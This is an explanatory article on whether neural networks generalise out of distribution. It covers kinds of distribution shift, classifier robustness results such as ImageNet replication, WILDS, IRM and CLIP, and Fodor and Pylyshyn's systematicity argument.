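# Out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks: systematic or brittle?

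## What does it mean to generalise out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give right answers on cases that differ in kind from its training data. In statistics, a distribution assigns a probability to every possible case. A model's training examples come from the training distribution, and a case is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. This happens routinely, for example when engineers build a translation system on news articles and the public then uses it on social media posts. A network's behaviour on OOD cases is also some of the best evidence on an older theoretical question, which is whether the network learned a rule or a collection of patterns that happened to fit its training data.

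### Why the usual guarantee stops at the training distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training needs examples (x, y), where x is an input such as a photograph and y is the right output for it. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the network f is on one example, and the training algorithm changes the parameters little by little so as to shrink the average loss over all n examples:

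(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The goal is a small expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution to compute this from, so people use a sample instead, as pollsters do with an electorate. Since training fits the parameters to that sample, practitioners check the network on examples they held back. If it gets 95% of 10,000 such examples right, its accuracy over the whole distribution is very probably within half a percentage point of that.

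Inferring from a sample to later cases works only if both come from the same distribution. When they do not, the standard guarantees break down (Michel, 2021, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is relabelled a dog and every "dog" a cat. A classifier could not detect this change from the pictures. No method therefore generalises to every conceivable shift, and a claim about out-of-distribution performance means little unless it specifies what changed and what stayed fixed.

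### How a distribution can shift

The probability of input x occurring with output y is P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) is how often x occurs and P(y|x) is how likely y is given x.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them. In another example, from a textbook, a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men used students as its healthy controls. The two groups were easy to tell apart by differences in age and hormones that had nothing to do with the disease.

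Label shift is easier to see if the joint distribution is factored the other way, as P(y)P(x|y). P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, as when an illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. For example, the usual name for a soft drink differs between parts of the United States. These terms are not used consistently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, uses "label shift" for what Michel and the textbook call concept shift.

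A shift can do a good deal of damage without introducing anything new. Suppose that a classifier of animal photographs is right on 98% of daylight pictures and 68% of night pictures, and that 90% of the training distribution is daylight. Its accuracy there is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.68 = 0.95.

A wildlife park then connects it to cameras that take 70% of their pictures at night:

0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 0.77.

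The network and the animals are the same, and only the proportions of day and night pictures have changed, a case that Michel lists as sub-population shift. The classifier had always been poor on night pictures, but this had little effect on its average when they made up only 10% of the total. A standard remedy for this sort of covariate shift is to weight each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. A night picture then counts 0.70/0.10 = 7 times and a daylight picture 0.30/0.90, or one third, so that training minimises the average error for the mix of pictures the park actually has.

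### Cases that training could never have contained

If the training distribution had held no night pictures, the weight would be 0.70 divided by zero, and there would be no example to apply it to. Night pictures would then lie outside the distribution's support, the set of cases to which it gives non-zero probability. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) explain that rigorous guarantees exist if the test distribution shares the training support and the ratio of the two densities is bounded. Outside the support, they write, a deep network's performance "can be arbitrarily poor" unless its designers add further knowledge of the problem. One of their examples is a system that learns to reach goals inside one box-shaped region and then receives goals from another.

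The terms used in the last few paragraphs are not well defined for inputs that the training distribution never produces. At such an input x, P(y|x) has no definite value under the training distribution, so we can't clearly say whether it changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes this point about the standard definitions and proposes replacements that compare nearby inputs instead.

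More training data does not help a learner generalise if the data still doesn't cover the distinctions the test depends on. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that generalisation can fail even when the training support is infinite. For example, a learner that receives only even numbers, however many, cannot tell the rule "accept every number" from the rule "accept every even number", because the two agree on everything it will ever receive. A network's failure in such a case should not count against it, since a perfect reasoner with the same data would also have to guess.

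A reasoner who knew something about the form of the rule would not have to guess. Suppose each entry in a table is a row number times a column number. If three corners of a square are 6, 10 and 9, with 6 diagonally opposite the missing entry, the fourth must be 10 × 9 / 6 = 15. If the entries follow no rule, the fourth cannot be inferred from the other three. Netanyahu and colleagues use a more general version of this idea. They rewrite an unfamiliar input as a familiar input plus a familiar difference, which turns a case outside the support into a new pairing of known things. They then prove a bound on the error when the pairings have a suitable multiplicative structure. The bound depends on that assumption, and any successful prediction outside the support depends on some assumption about the rule.

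Experiments on neural networks mostly test three kinds of change. In the first, the surroundings or style are new, as with the cartoons, or when a translation system is given internet slang for the first time. In the second, called compositional generalisation, familiar parts appear in new combinations. In the third, called length generalisation, problems are longer or need more steps than any in training; a common design puts all the longer sentences in the test set. Hupkes and colleagues give a finer list, with separate entries for transfer between languages and between tasks.

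To generalise to new combinations of familiar parts, a model needs training data with what *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls compositional support, meaning that every part that occurs in the test also occurs, in the same slot, in training. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The paper describes images with two slots, each holding a small figure called a sprite. Training included every sprite in each slot, but only alongside one fixed "base" sprite in the other. With ten sprites per slot, that would be 19 of the 100 possible pairs. The model fitted its training distribution almost perfectly but failed on the full set of pairs.

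### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test

Out-of-distribution generalisation is often framed as a question of whether networks merely interpolate between their training examples or can also extrapolate beyond them. A new point is usually defined as an interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training points (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them) and an extrapolation if it falls outside. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 dimensions practically every new point falls outside, which would make the distinction of little use for such data.

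The intuition, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. A 100-dimensional ball shrunk to 95% of its radius keeps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its volume. Nearly all random points from the ball therefore lie close to its surface, and a new point tends to fall outside the convex hull of the old ones, the smallest convex region that contains them. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for this case: as the dimension d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to zero if the number of training points stays below 2^(d/2)/d. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 11 trillion points at d = 100. By comparison, CIFAR, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each.

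The three researchers found that interpolation was no easier when the data lay along a one-dimensional curve, an extreme case of the thin curved surface on which real images may lie. The difficulty depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested a network's internal features, which might be better organised than pixels. They used randomly chosen features from a trained network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

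These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks do very well on such images. Networks can therefore succeed while extrapolating in the geometric sense, and knowing that a case lies outside the hull predicts almost nothing about whether they will. The result is not evidence that networks apply rules, because it concerns where the data lie and not what a network computes there. How far a case lies outside the hull may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) confirms that image classification needs extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes its extent as "significant yet limited".

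The convex hull is defined by a finite sample, while the support is defined by the distribution the sample came from. A new point drawn from a high-dimensional ball is inside the support but almost certainly outside the hull of the sample. Netanyahu and colleagues use "extrapolation" for cases outside the support, which are much harder to generalise to.

### Language models and the problem of unknown training data

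Much of the current argument concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from the positions before it. Attention compares the position's "query" vector q with the "key" vector k of each earlier position, and weights that earlier position's contribution in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. A small network then processes each position separately. The top layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and training on very large amounts of text makes the actual next token more probable.

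A large language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. It complicates the idea of a training distribution, because some of the relevant data arrives only when the model is used. Hupkes and colleagues noted that few studies had examined how the training and test data relate in this setting.

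A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing each token. A chain of thought loosens this limit because the model writes intermediate steps, each of which becomes input for the next, whereas a direct model gives its answer at once. Reasoning models are language models that developers train further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In a typical scheme, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the final answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds of chain that led to high-scoring answers more probable. A reasoning model might solve a hard new problem if the problem breaks up into steps that are each familiar.

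It is often impossible to establish whether a problem is new to a language model, because the training data are enormous and the developers of many leading models do not publish them. Hupkes and colleagues labelled many experiments "assumed shift" because the experimenters supposed that training and test data differed but did not, or could not, check. The main worry is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. Suppose that a model has memorised 30% of a test and can solve 40% of the rest by its own methods. It will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it came from memorisation. Undisclosed data also weaken the evidence from failures, since researchers cannot confirm that the training data included what the model needed to solve the problem.

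One way to make sure that test data is new to a model is to train a small model on controlled data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model that learns from scratch, letter by letter, from machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors. The experimenters then add errors to a chosen share of the words, and can be fairly sure that these are new to the model. The other way is to estimate how much the test data overlaps with the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, reports with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models have an overlap of 5% or less with one of its image sets. This overlap can't be counted for closed models, so they need a separate, less direct argument. Small controlled experiments make it more certain that the test data is new, but their results may not carry over to the systems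 that people use.

### The two positions

On the systematic view, networks with enough varied training learn to represent the parts of a problem and the operations that combine them, and then apply these to new cases. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes how this could work with facts. A model learns from several experts who each know part of a web of facts. If it stores these facts in a shared internal form, it can combine facts from different experts to answer questions that no single expert could. Holders of this view expect accuracy on new combinations to stay close to accuracy on old ones, and irrelevant changes of names or wording to have little effect. They expect some failures, but think these have identifiable causes, such as a gap in the training data or too little room to write out the steps, and will go away once someone fixes the cause.

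The brittle view starts from the training objective. Minimising average loss rewards anything that predicts the answer on the training distribution, so it doesn't reward a general rule more than a shortcut that works equally well there but not in general. Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which models with excellent scores on randomly held-out data turned out to depend on simple heuristics of this kind. On this view, accuracy should depend on how closely a problem resembles the training data. It should be high for common forms, lower for rare ones, and liable to drop when a problem gets longer or changes in a way a person would hardly notice. More data would widen the range of problems a model handles well, but accuracy would still drop outside that range. Much of the theoretical support for this view goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn,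 who argued in 1988 that a mind able to think "John saw Mary" can also think "Mary saw John", and that neural networks give no reason to expect this.

Researchers who call neural networks systematic and those who call them brittle both expect high scores within the training distribution, and neither side can fault a network when the training data don't determine the rule. They disagree about cases where the training data contain all the parts and would lead a person to the rule. Even in these cases, a single score is weak evidence for either view. A network that scores 70% on new combinations might apply the right rule but sometimes slip, or it might have the rule for seven kinds of case in ten and no rule for the others. The two would produce different patterns of errors. Slips should become more frequent as the number of steps grows and depend little on how common the wording is, whereas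 a missing rule should cause failures on the same kinds of case every time.

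## How do image and text classifiers behave when the data shift?

Much of the early evidence on distribution shift comes from classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories. Most of it concerns new surroundings or styles, the first of the three kinds of change described above. The accuracies below are for models from about 2012 to 2022 and don't show how accurate current models are.

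### How much accuracy the models lost

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same ImageNet test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new ones by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object. They did much the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

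Chance could not explain drops this large on a test of 10,000 images. The evidence was also against a more worrying explanation, that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. If it had, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was about 1.7 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels, which differed in how often workers had picked the images. In the version where workers had picked the average image 73% of the time, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher.

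The first version of the new test set was meant to match the original, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in the matching. With as few as ten workers per image, the share who pick an image is a noisy estimate of its true selection rate. An image picked by seven workers in ten may have a true rate of 60% or 80%, and among unfiltered Flickr photographs the lower rate is more often the true one. After remeasuring the rates and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, so most of the drop came from a harder mix of pictures. The drop is still evidence about the models, since a small test on CIFAR-10 found that people had no significant extra trouble with the new images that were hardest for the models.

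*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog and electronic noise, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption, a model's error rates are added up over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. Its error rate on clean photographs was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so it had improved much more on clean pictures than on corrupted ones. On a second measure, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Some larger designs did better, with the best at about 80. The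 paper also cites work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to make networks handle other types, though a person would probably treat all of them as blur.

Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to the shifts that happen in use, so *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The table gives the scores of ordinarily trained models on six of them. Scores are percentages correct except for iWildCam, where the score is an average over species that counts rare and common ones equally.

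| Dataset | Task | Harder condition | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Cameras not in training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue slides | A hospital not in training | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
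| Amazon | Judge the sentiment of reviews | User at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | Code collections not in training | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A low score on new data may only mean that the new data are harder. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues checked this by training another model on data that included some from the test distribution. It scored 48.6 on the same kind of test images, so the task was learnable and the 16-point gap came from the shift. They could not do this for every dataset, and the CivilComments figure compares the average comment with the worst group. The ten datasets are not a fair sample of real shifts, because they were chosen for their large drops. Koh and colleagues left out several cases where they found no appreciable drop, such as recognising objects for self-driving cars in new locations and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by new users.

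### Accuracy on the line

The models that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and a plot of each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the old ones is almost a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found the same pattern in satellite images from later years, in several re-collections of CIFAR-10 and, less precisely, in photographs from new wildlife cameras. For the re-collected ImageNet and CIFAR-10 sets, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models.

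The lines are straightest on a probit scale. This replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why a line might appear, though they did not claim it was the true explanation. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the whole set is

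Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The model's probit accuracy is then (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. The same holds on a second test set with a different μ and σ, so the two probit accuracies are linearly related. If the second set is harder by 0.4 on this scale and has the same spread, a model at 80% (probit 0.84) drops to 67% (probit 0.44), while the same shift takes a model at 95% only to 89%.

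Models fell on the same line when Miller and colleagues changed the network's design, stopped training early or used as little as 1% of the training data. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new image by comparing it with stored examples, also fell on it. A network's place on the line is therefore not evidence that it has learned a rule that such methods lack. It is not evidence against this either, because the line only relates overall accuracy on the original data to overall accuracy on the shifted data.

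The line also fits poorly in some cases. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images independently, the line explained only 44% of the variation. A possible reason, based on their theory that treats each class as a cloud of points with a bell-curve distribution, is that independent noise changes the way neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the line explained 93%.

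Since accurate models usually do better under a shift anyway, a high score on shifted data doesn't mean that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the distance above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. They compare one model that falls from 80% to 75% with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, extended slightly because no model then reached 90%, predicts shifted accuracies of 68.6% and 79.7%. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7, although the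 second is more accurate on both tests.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust. Most of these features did little or nothing to raise accuracy on natural shifts above what a model's standard test accuracy predicted, even when they helped with artificial shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which in several cases added one or two percentage points, though one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

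### Shortcuts and underspecification

One explanation for these losses is that networks rely on shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. They note that animal psychologists and teachers have met similar problems, so shortcut learning may be common to learning systems in general.

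The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues made to study this problem, places waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, with most birds on the matching one. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, half of each kind of bird, and 95% of each kind have the matching background. That gives two groups of 475 pictures with matching backgrounds and two groups of 25 without. A network that used only the background would get 950 pictures right, scoring 100% on the large groups and 0% on the small ones. A network that used the bird's shape and was right 90% of the time in every group would get 900 right. Training that minimises average error favours the first network. On a test with half the birds on the wrong background, the first would score 50% and the second 90%.

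In practice networks tend to use some of both, so their accuracy on the small groups is low but not zero. The CivilComments result in the table shows the same pattern with text, at 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst group. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how deep networks generally tend to learn easier features before those that make up the object itself. If so, a network may rely more on the background than on the bird, even when the background predicts the answer no better.

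Sometimes the training data and procedure don't settle which features a network will use, a problem D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called underspecification. Networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution can then differ greatly on other data. For example, Miller and colleagues trained many networks on Camelyon17 tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, with different staining and imaging. Among networks with 95% accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each kind of network over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strongly distorting the training images reduced it a good deal but did not eliminate it. The ordinary test score would have been nearly useless to a hospital choosing between these networks.

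Models with higher accuracy in distribution often also have higher accuracy out of distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the line, but the relation can reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many nuisance features (features unrelated to the answer), can be enough to make models with higher accuracy in distribution do worse out of distribution. This is probably because a model can fit a wrong label only by using something peculiar to that example, which the nuisance features provide. Relying on these features does little harm while they keep their usual values but a lot when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, under conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

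### Invariant risk minimisation

If shortcuts are the problem, one remedy is to change what training rewards. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cameras. The idea is that a real cause of the answer should relate to it in the same way in every environment, while a shortcut's relation will often vary.

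IRM treats the network as two parts, a function Φ that turns the input into features and a simple classifier w that turns the features into an answer. It looks for features for which the same w is the best classifier in every environment. A direct search would have to find the best w in each environment for every candidate Φ, which is too expensive, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

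minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. ∇ is the gradient with respect to w, which measures how much that loss would change if one scaled the predictions up or down slightly. The gradient is zero when w = 1 is the best choice in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A small example, modelled on a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, shows how the penalty works. The task is to sort digits into two classes, coded −1 and +1. The shape of the digit, coded the same way, agrees with the class 75% of the time in both environments. Its colour agrees 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. On average, colour agrees with the class 85% of the time, more often than shape, so ordinary training will rely on it.

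To keep the sums short, this example uses squared error as the loss and compares just two predictors. The best multiple of colour for the two environments together is 0.7, with a total loss of 1.02. The best multiple of shape is 0.5, with a total loss of 1.50, so colour is better without the penalty. But the best multiple of colour is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so at 0.7 the two gradients are −0.14 and +0.14, and their squares add up to 0.0392. For shape, 0.5 is best in both environments and the gradients are zero. With λ = 100, the colour predictor's total rises to 1.02 + 3.92 = 4.94 and the shape predictor's stays at 1.50, so shape is better. In a new environment where colour agrees with the class only 10% of the time, the shape predictor would be right 75% of the time and the colour predictor 10%.

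This works only because colour matched the class at different rates in the two training environments. If it had matched 85% of the time in both, the penalty would have been zero for colour too, and IRM would not have rejected it.

When Koh and colleagues ran IRM on nine of their ten real-world datasets, it scored below ordinary training on eight. Some of the gaps were within the noise, but on iWildCam the score fell from 31.0 to 15.1. IRM did better only on CivilComments, where the worst group's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 66.3%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to their version also showing the network more examples from the minority groups. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 70.0% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, still far below the 92.2% average, and did not help on the other datasets.

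Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with DomainBed, a set of standard tests for methods of this kind. The special methods hardly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Tuning matters because IRM has an extra setting, λ, and a designer without data from the new environment can't pick the value that works best there. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing settings on a third set of environments, separate from those used for training and testing.

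The WILDS paper gives two responses to the disappointing results. Current methods were mostly made for other problems, and WILDS has data from many more environments than earlier tests, which future methods might exploit. The first seems fair for some methods, but IRM was made for exactly this problem. As for the second, more environments are not enough if a method can't use them. iWildCam has photographs from 323 cameras, and IRM still halved the score there.

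### What more varied data achieved

A much larger gain came from a change of training data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of short descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. This is called "zero-shot" classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular set of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on seven natural shifts away from ImageNet, including sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions. CLIP models were much more accurate under shift than other models with the same ImageNet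 accuracy, and the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift shrank by up to 75%. Overlap between the training and test images probably does not explain this. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of the test images had near-copies in CLIP's training data, and the overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

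- the size of the training set
- the distribution of the training images
- the use of language in training
- the use of written descriptions at test time
- the type of loss function

Earlier work had already ruled out training-set size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, because more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. To test whether training on language was the explanation, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP. Changing the written descriptions or the loss function gave no real gain in robustness either.

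In another experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million varied Flickr images, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then gave it class labels by searching the captions for class names, without a language model. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause of the robustness, and that language helped mainly by making it easy to gather such images without labelling them by hand. These models were much weaker than the full CLIP, which scores about 76% on ImageNet, so the conclusion about CLIP itself is an inference from smaller cases, though a well-supported one because the comparisons held the images fixed.

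When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's training data, CLIP lost most of its effective robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about three years of progress at the time, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artworks and other renditions and 2.8 on sketches. The new classifier had presumably picked up patterns that hold for ImageNet's photographs but not for the shifted datasets.

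How well CLIP generalises out of distribution depends on whether the test images are new to CLIP or only to models trained on ImageNet. Sketches are very different from ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's 400 million training images from the web probably include many of them. To test CLIP on images that were new to it, Radford and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that almost nothing in its training data resembled. CLIP got 88% of them right, less than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and relies on the hope that a large enough training set will cover everything. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a later and broader test, found that CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally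 no better on the other tests.

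## Why did Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that neural networks could be systematic?

CLIP owed much of its robustness to a training set so broad that few ordinary pictures were new to it. People seem to need less experience with sentences, since they understand many they have never heard. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that this ability comes from a kind of structure in the mind that a neural network can easily lack.

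Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, which tries to explain thinking with networks of simple units that pass activity to one another over weighted connections. They defended an older approach, which they called Classical, that explains thinking as operations on symbols, like those of an ordinary computer. Both sides held that the mind has internal states that represent things in the world, but they disagreed about whether those states have meaningful parts.

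### Symbols that contain their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" on the tape physically contains "A", but nothing inside the network's "A and B" node means A. The node labels are there for the human reader, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped them.

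Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical model as one that builds complex representations from meaningful parts and applies operations to them according to their structure. The rule "from P and Q, write P" therefore works even when P is a long expression that the machine has never held before. Spreading a representation over many units does not supply such parts. A pattern across 100 units has 100 pieces, but perhaps none of them, alone or in groups, means "John".

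### The steps of the argument

People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky explain this productivity by recursion, in which rules can apply again to their own output. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that recursion was essential to human thought, since people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". People also often do better with more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory rather than by knowledge of the language. But a connectionist could still deny that human abilities are unlimited even in principle, so Fodor and Pylyshyn based their main argument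 on a weaker assumption.

A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this connection between abilities systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it and can learn one sentence without the other. A grammar explains systematicity because the same rule covers both sentences in such a pair. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and a sentence can be made from a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences. If sentences had no parts, understanding one of these would no more imply understanding the other than knowing the word "rabbit" implies knowing "tree".

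Fodor and Pylyshyn then extended the argument from sentences to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts probably have the same parts. They expected this to hold for animals too, since it would be strange to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

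Inference follows the same pattern. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". On the Classical account, one operation draws both inferences because the premises have the same form. A network could have connections that support both, but it could equally well have connections that support the inference from two names and from four, but not from three.

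Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that nothing in a network's architecture rules out such gaps, so any collection of connected nodes is a possible mind, just as any collection of items is a possible list. They did not claim that every network must have these gaps. A connectionist could stipulate that every network with a node for "John loves Mary" also has one for "Mary loves John", but would then have to explain what mechanism enforces this, and the only such mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of was a Classical one.

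*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, presents the result as a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by building a symbol system out of units, it only describes how brains might implement the Classical theory and is not an alternative to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object in principle to networks as implementations. They pointed out that an ordinary computer is also a network of elements that pass excitation to each other, although it works on symbols at a higher level.

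### Behaving systematically and explaining it

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol system, and therefore that it can behave systematically. Their question was whether a network's architecture explains why minds are always systematic. Many later writers merge this question with whether a network can be systematic at all. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, separate the two using a tiny language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", then aRb means "John loves Mary" and bRa means "Mary loves John".

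One speaker of this language might store the four sentences as a list and make no mistakes. For so small a language, a list is probably the most efficient method. Another speaker might store two names, one relation and the rule "name, relation, name", which yields the same four sentences. The two speakers behave identically. If every speaker anyone has ever met knows all four sentences, and nobody knows only three, the list doesn't explain why, because a list without bRa is just as good a list. The rule does, because leaving out bRa would require a further rule.

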